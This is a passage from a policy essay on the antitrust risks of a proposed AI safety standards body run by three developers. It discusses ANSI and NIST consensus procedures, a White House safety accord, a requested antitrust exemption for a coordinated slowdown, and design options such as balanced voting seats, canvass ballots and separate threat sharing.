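| Balance | Unmet so far | The only known participants are three AI developers |
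| Due process | Unknown | No published procedures for notice, drafts or objections |
| Appeals process | Unknown | No published route of complaint |
| Consensus | Unknown | No published voting rule |

Balance is the hardest safeguard to fix later because the founders will decide who votes. If an AI authority invited hospitals, small developers and independent testers to advise it but let only its founders vote, it would repeat the arrangement that the Justice Department found inadequate at the GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

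No voting rule among the three founders would solve this. If each had one vote and a standard needed two-thirds, any two could impose a test that their own models passed and the third company's model failed. If standards required unanimity, each founder could veto a test its own model would fail. Under either rule, smaller developers and customers would have no vote.

The authority's three tasks carry different risks. A common format for reporting incidents would not restrict anyone's sales, provided that the reports left out unreleased products and other business plans. A test that every model must pass before release could keep a rival off the market, particularly if running it takes more computing power than a small company can afford.

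The authority's power to certify auditors deserves as much attention as its power to write tests. ANSI forbids its standards to name a particular testing body, partly to preserve competition among laboratories. A list of certified auditors is easier to defend if any firm that meets published criteria can join it. But the companies behind the authority would also be the auditors' customers. An auditor that found a serious fault in a founder's model might fear losing both the contract and the certificate it needs to work for anyone else. It also could not easily continue its work without the developers' help, whereas NSS Labs continued without help from security vendors.

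### The accord at the White House

Five days after the report about the authority, President Donald Trump signed a separate document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection in the accord: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation. "Morally binding" has no legal force, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises its terms to the companies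 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

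Outsiders therefore get a limited role. An auditor can check a company's conduct, but the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. Independent directors can question executives, but they serve the company, not its customers or rivals. The reported terms give nobody outside the companies and the government a say in what the controls should require. If a company's internal standard is weak, the public could learn little from even an honest audit about whether a model is safe.

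The accord's reliance on internal standards lowers the antitrust risk if each company decides for itself how to control its models, because the six have then agreed only to have safeguards, not on their content. The risk grows if they settle the content together. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the American news site Semafor, notes that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. Someone will have to define them, and the planned authority, whose three founders all signed the accord, would be an obvious candidate.

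Nvidia's signature could also become important because Nvidia makes chips that other developers use to train their models. The reported terms do not call for Nvidia to refuse chips to anyone. If it later agreed with its largest customers to supply only developers that met their standard, a developer it cut off could compare itself with Radiant Burners.

The officials involved know both kinds of regulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. Their participation may reassure the companies, but Ronald Carr warned OMB in 1982 that government participation does not shield private conduct from the antitrust laws.

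Meta's position shows that a company can accept a promise to supervise itself and still object to a standards body designed by three of its rivals. Meta signed the accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the industry standards body (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Juan Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

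### The request for an antitrust exemption

Some AI companies also want to coordinate the pace of development, which raises a harder legal problem than a common test does. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used the term "moat-digging" to accuse them of building a barrier against competitors. Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to add an exemption to that year's defence bill, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

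The developers have a serious argument that a company delaying a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to rivals that do not wait, so each may be willing to slow down only if the others do too. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. Altman also asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for national and international standards. These requests, and the companies' original preference for federal oversight, count against the view that they wanted to avoid government oversight from the start.

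But an agreement among competitors to hold back a product is very close to an agreement to restrict output. After *Professional Engineers*, the companies could not defend it merely by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe. They would need to show that the restraint improved competition, for instance by giving buyers reliable information about dangerous models, or persuade Congress to change the law.

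In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), a leading scholar of American antitrust law, proposes a standards body as a better course than a "naked" agreement among competitors to restrain innovation, meaning one unconnected to any wider cooperation that benefits buyers. He accepts that AI may need more restraint, doubts that Congress can respond fast enough, and thinks that lawsuits after an injury cannot replace rules that apply before a product is sold. But he considers a naked agreement unlikely to work because competitors will choose the most profitable limit on innovation, which will almost certainly allow much less innovation than the public would want.

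Hovenkamp links to a 1969 case, in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, as an example of the courts' attitude to such agreements. The comparison has two weaknesses. The carmakers settled, so no trial determined whether they had broken the law. They were also accused of holding back a technology that would have made their products safer, whereas AI developers say they would hold back products that are too dangerous. The case is still a useful warning, because an industry that jointly controls the pace of research can delay safeguards as well as hazards. Hovenkamp allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' resistance.

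Under his alternative, members of a standards body could agree not to deploy a product that the body had identified as unsafe. This rule could also slow development, but it would depend on evidence about a particular model. For example, the members might agree not to release any model that helps an untrained person complete more than five of 100 steps towards making a pathogen. A developer whose model fails could add safeguards and release it as soon as it passes. If the members instead agreed to release nothing for six months, even a developer with a demonstrably safe model would have to wait. A threshold that no new model could meet might have the same effect as a pause, and a court would then want to know how the members had chosen it.

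Hovenkamp expects courts to judge genuine standard setting under the rule of reason and to uphold most reasonable processes. He relies partly on *Eliason*, where manufacturers could read the requirements for food equipment before selling a product. He also says that a body covering a whole industry will typically have market power, so the planned authority could not count on a suit failing for lack of market power, as Pacific Stationery's did. His support for a "properly constructed" body is not an endorsement of this one. His article appeared on 15 September, before the reports that the authority would have no government oversight.

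Hovenkamp argues against legislation partly because he thinks lawmaking is too political and represents too many interest groups. This argument is in tension with the federal idea of balance, because a balanced standards body has to admit many of the same groups. Admitting them will slow it somewhat, since three companies can agree faster than a committee that includes their customers and rivals. But the companies could not then claim that their customers and rivals had a fair chance to change the result.

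Opponents of an exemption do not necessarily oppose cooperation on safety. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request a "ruse", but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also offers a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the American developers, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said that the dispute was about who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests they protect. Gomez has an obvious reason to object as a competitor, but openness and balance are meant to address this very objection, and the founders have not yet published a response to it.

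The motive for the request matters less to the legal outcome than either side suggests. A company may sincerely fear its own technology and also benefit when smaller rivals have to stop. An exemption for a "coordinated slowdown" would protect the agreement whatever the motive, unless Congress limited the exemption to particular hazards, set an end date or had an agency approve each restraint. FINRA's history offers a precedent for agency approval, since the SEC's review is why courts tolerate restraints they would otherwise condemn.

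In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) rejects a regulator under White House control and argues that AI companies, which already have internal safety systems, need independent standard setting and auditing. The reported authority would be independent of the White House, but its independence from the companies would depend on who funds it, who appoints its board and who can dismiss its chief executive. Of these, only the source of funding is at all predictable.

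### Guidance, existing law and the new bills

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of contributors whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents the debate as one between relying on existing law and asking the antitrust agencies for clearer guidance. Guidance would help companies that want to share test methods, especially since the agencies in 2024 withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But it would not bind a court or prevent a rival from suing, so it is a poor substitute for an exemption if the companies intend a joint pause.

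Existing law offers some protection to a body that wants only to write standards. The authority could describe its procedures to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, as the GSMA did, but private plaintiffs could still sue. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 goes further for a body with all five attributes. It guarantees the rule of reason and, if the body has notified the antitrust agencies of its work, limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of three times that loss. This protection covers the standards body but not the competitors on its committees, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face treble damages for their own conduct.

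Congress could also take the decision away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

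The SAFE draft bears most directly on the proposed exemption. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A developer that obeyed such a limit would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors, so it would have much less need for an antitrust exemption. Smaller developers could take their objections to a public agency instead of a committee of their rivals. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the three companies keep to their timetable, their authority could be writing standards for more than a year before the federal limits applied.

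## What a developer-only process would have to change

A body whose rules let only AI developers vote cannot meet the federal or ANSI definitions of openness and balance, even if it publishes drafts and answers letters. The planned authority could meet them if its founders gave up sole control of the final vote. The founders could still write first drafts, supply most of the technical evidence and exchange warnings in private. The change would take time and money, and they would sometimes lose votes.

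### Twenty-four seats

Suppose the authority set up a consensus body of 24 members to vote on a safety test for new models. Under ANSI's one-third benchmark for safety standards, developers could hold eight of the seats. The other 16 might be divided like this:

| Interest category | Who belongs | Seats |
|---|---|---:|
| AI developers | Companies that train AI models and offer them to others, whether frontier developers or not | 8 |
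| Business users | Hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI models but do not sell them | 5 |
| Public-interest groups | Consumer, labour, patient and civil liberties organisations | 4 |
| Independent evaluators | Firms and researchers that test or audit models and do not sell them | 3 |
| Insurers | Companies that cover losses caused by AI | 2 |
| Government | Agencies that buy AI or respond to its hazards | 2 |

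All developers have to share the eight seats, because separate categories for frontier and smaller developers would look like the evasion that ANSI forbids. Developers would argue over how to divide the seats. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum each took one, only two would remain for everyone else who trains models, so the body might have to rotate seats or reserve some for small companies.

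Insurers have only two seats here, but they may be unusually effective members. In *Setting Safety Standards*, a comparison of private and government safety rules, Cheit (1990) found several safety advocates whom critics of private standards had overlooked. Insurers pressed Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation, for stricter requirements on metal chimneys. Unions represented airline pilots and grain workers on fire protection committees. These groups had their own reasons to prevent accidents and could pay for their own experts, which consumer groups could seldom do.

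Developers could still pass a standard over the objections of every insurer, agency and public-interest group if their closest business partners, the business users and evaluators, voted with them. Eight developers, five business users and three evaluators make 16 votes, exactly the two-thirds that ANSI's sample voting rule requires. Business users have good reason to resist a weak standard, because they suffer when a model fails. Evaluators may find it harder to resist if developers pay for most of their work.

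### Members who fit two categories

ANSI tells standards bodies to classify members by the business interests of their employer, or of whoever sponsors their participation. A cloud company that also builds models might ask for a seat as a supplier of computing power, but for a standard on testing models it belongs with the developers. Classifications could differ for a standard on data-centre security, where a small developer that rents the cloud company's machines would be a user. ANSI allows a member's category to change from one standard to another, but advises bodies to get the member's written agreement first, to avoid suspicion that they are reclassifying members to achieve balance.

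An evaluator paid by a developer is harder to classify. If the developer pays for the evaluator's time on the committee, the evaluator should normally count as a developer. But an evaluator might attend at its own expense and still earn most of its income by testing that developer's models. ANSI defines a sponsor as someone who pays specifically for participation, so this evaluator has no sponsor, although the standards body must consider whether other funding affects its classification. An AI standards body could set a clearer limit, for instance by counting an evaluator as a developer if it gets more than a fifth of its income from developers. A strict limit might leave few firms eligible for the evaluator seats, in which case university researchers without developer funding could take them.

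Even precise categories can leave people out. For its standards on fingerprints and other biometric data, NIST has separate categories for vendors, researchers, practitioners such as forensic examiners, and the agencies that own large identification systems. The people whose fingerprints are in those systems have no category of their own. A group representing them would have to join under "general interest".

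### Four designs

If the authority sought ANSI accreditation, it would submit its procedures for review and take on continuing duties, including the annual compliance form and regular audits described in ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025). The founders would then have an outside reviewer they could not dismiss. They could keep more control over the procedures than over the standards, because ANSI reviews changes to a body's procedures but does not require a consensus vote on them. The mobile operators' association gave non-operators a share of control over its procedures as well.

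The developers could instead draft a text in private and submit it to an open ballot at an existing accredited body. ANSI permits this, but the developers might start using the text before anyone else has voted. In the 1980s, Underwriters Laboratories had its own engineers write standards, tested products against them, and only later sent them out for ANSI approval. Its officials told Cheit privately that a failure to get approval would not have stopped them. The laboratory did not make the products it tested, however. If three AI developers used their text before the ballot, a rival could lose a year's sales before winning the vote, so the developers would need to promise not to require the test until the vote was over.

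A canvass is that ballot held by correspondence, and an accredited body can use it for a text written elsewhere. The last design, separating confidential threat sharing from standard writing, can be combined with any of the others. The sharing group could stay closed as long as it made no rules.

| Design | Openness | Balance | Due process | Appeals | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI accreditation | Met | Sought, with documented recruitment | Met | Met, with further review by ANSI | Met |
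| Private draft, then open ballot | Met only from the ballot stage | Depends on the receiving body's members | Met only from the ballot stage | Met for the receiving body's actions | Met if voters can change the text |
| Canvass under NIST's procedures | Met | Depends on who joins the list; needs a one-third limit for safety | Met | Met | Met |
| Separate threat sharing | Unmet in the sharing group | Unmet in the sharing group | Not needed for voluntary warnings | Needed if the group excludes or expels companies | Not needed for voluntary warnings |

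The first three rows assume that the body follows its rules. In the last design, the separate standards group would still need all five attributes, and it could get them through any of the other three designs.

### How a canvass works

NIST first lists the organisations and people known to be directly affected by the proposed standard, along with any who have come forward. It writes to them about the project and gives them at least 30 days to say whether they want to vote and in which interest category. Those who accept form the consensus body. NIST can add others until the ballot closes.

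Each member then receives the complete draft, an account of how it was written, a list of the other voters with their affiliations and categories, and a ballot. Members have 30 days to vote yes, vote no with reasons, or abstain with a comment. A member can get one 15-day extension for a good reason. People not on the list can comment during ANSI's public review.

To pass, a standard needs yes votes from a majority of the list and two-thirds of those who vote, leaving out abstentions and unexplained "no" votes. In an AI body, the majority requirement would prevent eight developers from winning just because most other members failed to reply, though they could still win if enough of the others abstained. Recirculation adds 30 days when objections remain unresolved or the text changes substantively.

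A party with a procedural complaint can take it to a panel of three people with no stake in the dispute. At least two must be acceptable to that party and at least two to NIST. An AI authority that copied this rule could not choose the whole panel itself.

NIST also has a procedure for answering questions about what a finished standard means. It consults experts, publishes a proposed answer, sends it to the members who voted on the standard and considers their comments. A similar procedure would have made it much harder for one committee chairman to condemn a competitor's boiler device by letter, as happened in *Hydrolevel*. An AI authority would face similar questions whenever a developer asked whether an unusual model had passed a test.

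An AI body would have to change one part of NIST's procedure, the 50 per cent cap on each interest category's share of the consensus body. If a category exceeds the cap, NIST requires at least two recruitment efforts. This rule is too loose for a safety standard under ANSI's benchmark, and the canvass method does not require so high a limit.

Voting by correspondence saves small organisations the cost of travelling to meetings, but they have less chance to shape the draft because it is complete when they first see it. A canvass therefore suits a standard whose main choices are easy to explain, such as a format for reporting incidents. For a test with contested assumptions, the authority should run open technical meetings before the ballot.

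### Expertise

Developers can explain their evidence to a balanced committee without holding most of its votes, and *Allied Tube* left the steel companies free to do the same. Their evidence matters because they can fairly say that few outsiders understand frontier models as well as their own staff do. A committee that ignored those staff might choose a test that misses the hazard.

Cheit offers some evidence on whether private expertise produces good safety rules. The study compared four private standards with four government standards on the same subjects, using documents and 72 interviews, most from 1984 and 1985. Because reliable estimates of costs and benefits were scarce, Cheit asked only whether credible evidence showed that a standard had real benefits and that its costs were not far out of proportion to them.

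| Subject | Government standard | Private standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevator explosions | Reasonable | Too lax |
| Aircraft fires | Too strict | Too strict |
| Woodstoves | Too strict | Reasonable |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |

Half the standards on each side were reasonable, so the study does not support the idea that private experts always write weak rules. The one lax standard, for grain elevators, is still a useful warning. Grain dust can explode, and explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987. Experts knew they could reduce the danger by removing sources of ignition and by controlling the dust. The private committee's members knew how grain elevators worked, but they relied on the first method and avoided serious dust controls, which the industry opposed as costly.

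The private committee on gas heater standards made a smaller omission. It accepted several costly improvements but would not require an inexpensive sensor that detects low oxygen until the government did. AI developers might likewise agree on elaborate tests but avoid the safeguard that most threatens their sales.

Cheit chose private bodies with good reputations and excluded trade associations because their interests were the narrowest. The results therefore provide little evidence about a body run entirely by competitors. The sample was also small, and the assessments were Cheit's own.

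Outsiders can also contribute knowledge that engineers lack. ANSI tells standards bodies that consumers can describe how people predictably misuse a product and what level of risk they would accept. Underwriters Laboratories tested kerosene heaters with the correct fuel, although owners sometimes contaminated it with petrol and caused dangerous flare-ups. Cheit found practical reasons for not testing contaminated fuel, since it was hard to decide how much petrol a fair test should include. Misuse is a large part of the danger from AI, so a committee cannot justify leaving it out on the grounds that correct use is easier to test.

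The non-developer members of an AI body would need technical help. The authority could employ its own engineers, as Underwriters Laboratories did, and let evaluators examine models before the vote. Developers would have to pay much of the cost, but the engineers would work for the whole committee. Members who don't know how to train a model could still ask why a developer proposed a danger threshold of five successful steps instead of two.

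### Dangerous and secret information

Some information should stay confidential, such as working jailbreaks and the steps in a biological weapons test. Developers also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets.

These reasons apply to much less than a whole standard. The authority could publish the hazard, the scoring method, the pass mark and the qualifications it requires of evaluators, while keeping the test questions secret. NIST lets a document contain material outside the text submitted for ANSI approval if the document clearly marks the difference. A confidential set of questions could therefore accompany a public standard. The requirements would have to stay public so that companies could read them and object.

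Someone other than the developers should still check the secret questions. The committee could choose security-cleared reviewers from the government, evaluator and public-interest categories, and have them report publicly on whether the questions match the published hazard. This would give outsiders less access than an ordinary public review. A developer whose model failed should also be able to have an independent expert inspect the questions in confidence.

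Separating threat sharing from standard writing also has antitrust advantages. Security staff could exchange the information they need to stop an attack, while lawyers limit discussion of unreleased products. If a new rule were needed, the staff could send the standards committee a description of the hazard without instructions for causing it. The committee would then decide on the rule in public.

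The closed group would still need fair entry conditions, because excluding competitors carries antitrust risk even after *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. A small developer that can protect confidential information should be able to receive urgent warnings even if it cannot afford full membership.

### Speed

An outdated AI test may be useless, so delay can reduce safety as well as profits. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) measured how conflict between companies affected the speed of standard setting at the IETF, the internet standards body that anyone can join.

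The IETF endorses the standards it publishes, but not its informational or experimental documents. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have much more reason to fight over an endorsement. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents to estimate ordinary delays, such as those caused by a slow chairman or a difficult technology. He used the share of organisations on each group's email list that had commercial addresses as a rough measure of commercial conflict.

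The sample contained 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 that their authors had revised at least once. Standards took an average of 774 days from the first draft to the last, compared with 595 days for the unendorsed documents. In the main estimate, each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, after allowing for delays that affected both kinds of document. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Other versions of the comparison gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point.

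These results suggest that excluding everyone else would not necessarily make a group of developers fast. Developers have rival products and may fight hard over a test that favours one of them. Simcoe found the largest delays in fields where innovation was rapid and companies had proprietary technology to protect. An AI body might therefore agree quickly on a format for incident reports but take much longer to agree on a test that could block a release.

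But the study also gives some support to the case for a smaller group. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, again after allowing for ordinary delays. Simcoe suggested that these authors had less to offer companies in a compromise. When he compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. Simcoe concluded that the desire for speed may conflict with open participation and consensus.

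The IETF was open throughout, so the study did not compare an open body with a closed one. The IETF's standards also mostly helped computers communicate, whereas an AI safety standard may have to settle how much risk the public should bear. Some delay may also be worthwhile. In Simcoe's model of bargaining, waiting can produce a better technology, but it becomes wasteful when companies hold out for private gain.

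There seem to be no comparable figures for American National Standards. NIST's rules give the minimum periods for a canvass: 30 days to recruit voters, 45 days for public comment on an electronic draft, with the ballot held at the same time, and 30 more if objections have to go back to the members. These total 105 days, excluding the time needed to write the draft, answer comments or get ANSI's approval. An appeal could roughly double that. Even then, the prescribed periods would be well under the 774 days that the average IETF standard took, which suggests that reaching agreement usually takes longer than giving notice.

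Government is not necessarily faster than private standard setters. Cheit found that the private grain elevator standard appeared more than 50 years before the federal workplace safety agency considered writing one, and the agency then took almost ten years to write it. Private bodies in the study also revised their standards over time, whereas agencies tended to issue one rule after a disaster and not revise it.

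An AI body could shorten the process while keeping it open. ANSI lets a body keep a standard under continuous maintenance, so anyone can propose changes at any time and the body doesn't need a new project notice for each revision. The AI body could then update a cyber test often, although each substantive change would still need public comment and a vote. In an emergency, it could issue a provisional standard under ANSI's rules. ANSI itself regards slow development as a problem, and its newsletter *What's New?* (2026) advertised a July summit on "faster, more adaptive development approaches".

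### Who can afford to attend

Some critics worry, conversely, that an open process can hide control by companies with the money to attend every meeting. *Internal governance of the IETF, W3C and IEEE* credits open internet bodies with letting a wider technical community look for errors, but calls their decision procedures "complex and often opaque". A newcomer may have the right to speak but not know which meeting will settle the question.

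The IETF's history supports this concern. According to Simcoe, the share of its participants who came from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001. Companies sent more people because the internet had become valuable, and the shift did not require anyone to exclude academics.

Cheit found that organised consumer groups had little influence on any of the four private standards. An engineer from Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, recalled casting the only negative vote at many meetings. A fixed limit on developers' seats would prevent them from outvoting everyone else, but it would not give a consumer group the staff to read every draft. The group might even lose its vote, because NIST removes members who miss two ballots in a row.

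Some standards bodies have tried to solve the problem by funding participation. ASTM, a large membership body, paid outside groups, including consumers, to help write certain standards, a practice that Cheit says government had abandoned. ANSI's consumer fund has begun to help pay the fees for American committees that work on international standards. Consumer representatives have also asked standards bodies to waive membership fees, provide mentors and pay travel costs in advance, because volunteers may be unable to wait for reimbursement.

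These examples show that paying outsiders is practical, but not how often the money changed a standard. Funding can also make critics dependent on the people they criticise. An AI authority could reduce that risk by collecting a fixed fee from developers and letting the public-interest members decide how to spend it. The grants should cover research and staff time as well as travel, and should last for a whole project so that developers could not end them after an unwelcome vote.

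### A letter from the Justice Department

Before starting work, the authority could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the mobile operators' association did. The department bases its review on the facts it receives, so a letter about an open standards process would offer little assurance if the founders had left out a private agreement to delay their models.

A letter can be useful on a narrow question. Simcoe notes that the department has used such letters to let standards bodies ask patent owners for their licensing terms before choosing a technology. Members had worried that discussing prices together might bring an antitrust suit. An AI authority could ask a similarly specific question about exchanging test results for unreleased models, describing who would see the results and what the results would leave out.

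The request would also give the founders a reason to improve their charter before they had much to defend. They could submit the seat limits, voting rules, appeals procedure and conditions for certifying auditors. The department might expect changes like those the mobile operators made.

As with the mobile operators, a letter would cover the process but not every standard it produced. Later officials could also reinterpret it, as they did with the IEEE letter. A letter would not stop an excluded company from suing. If the founders used an approved process to agree on a general pause, they would still need a defence for the pause itself.
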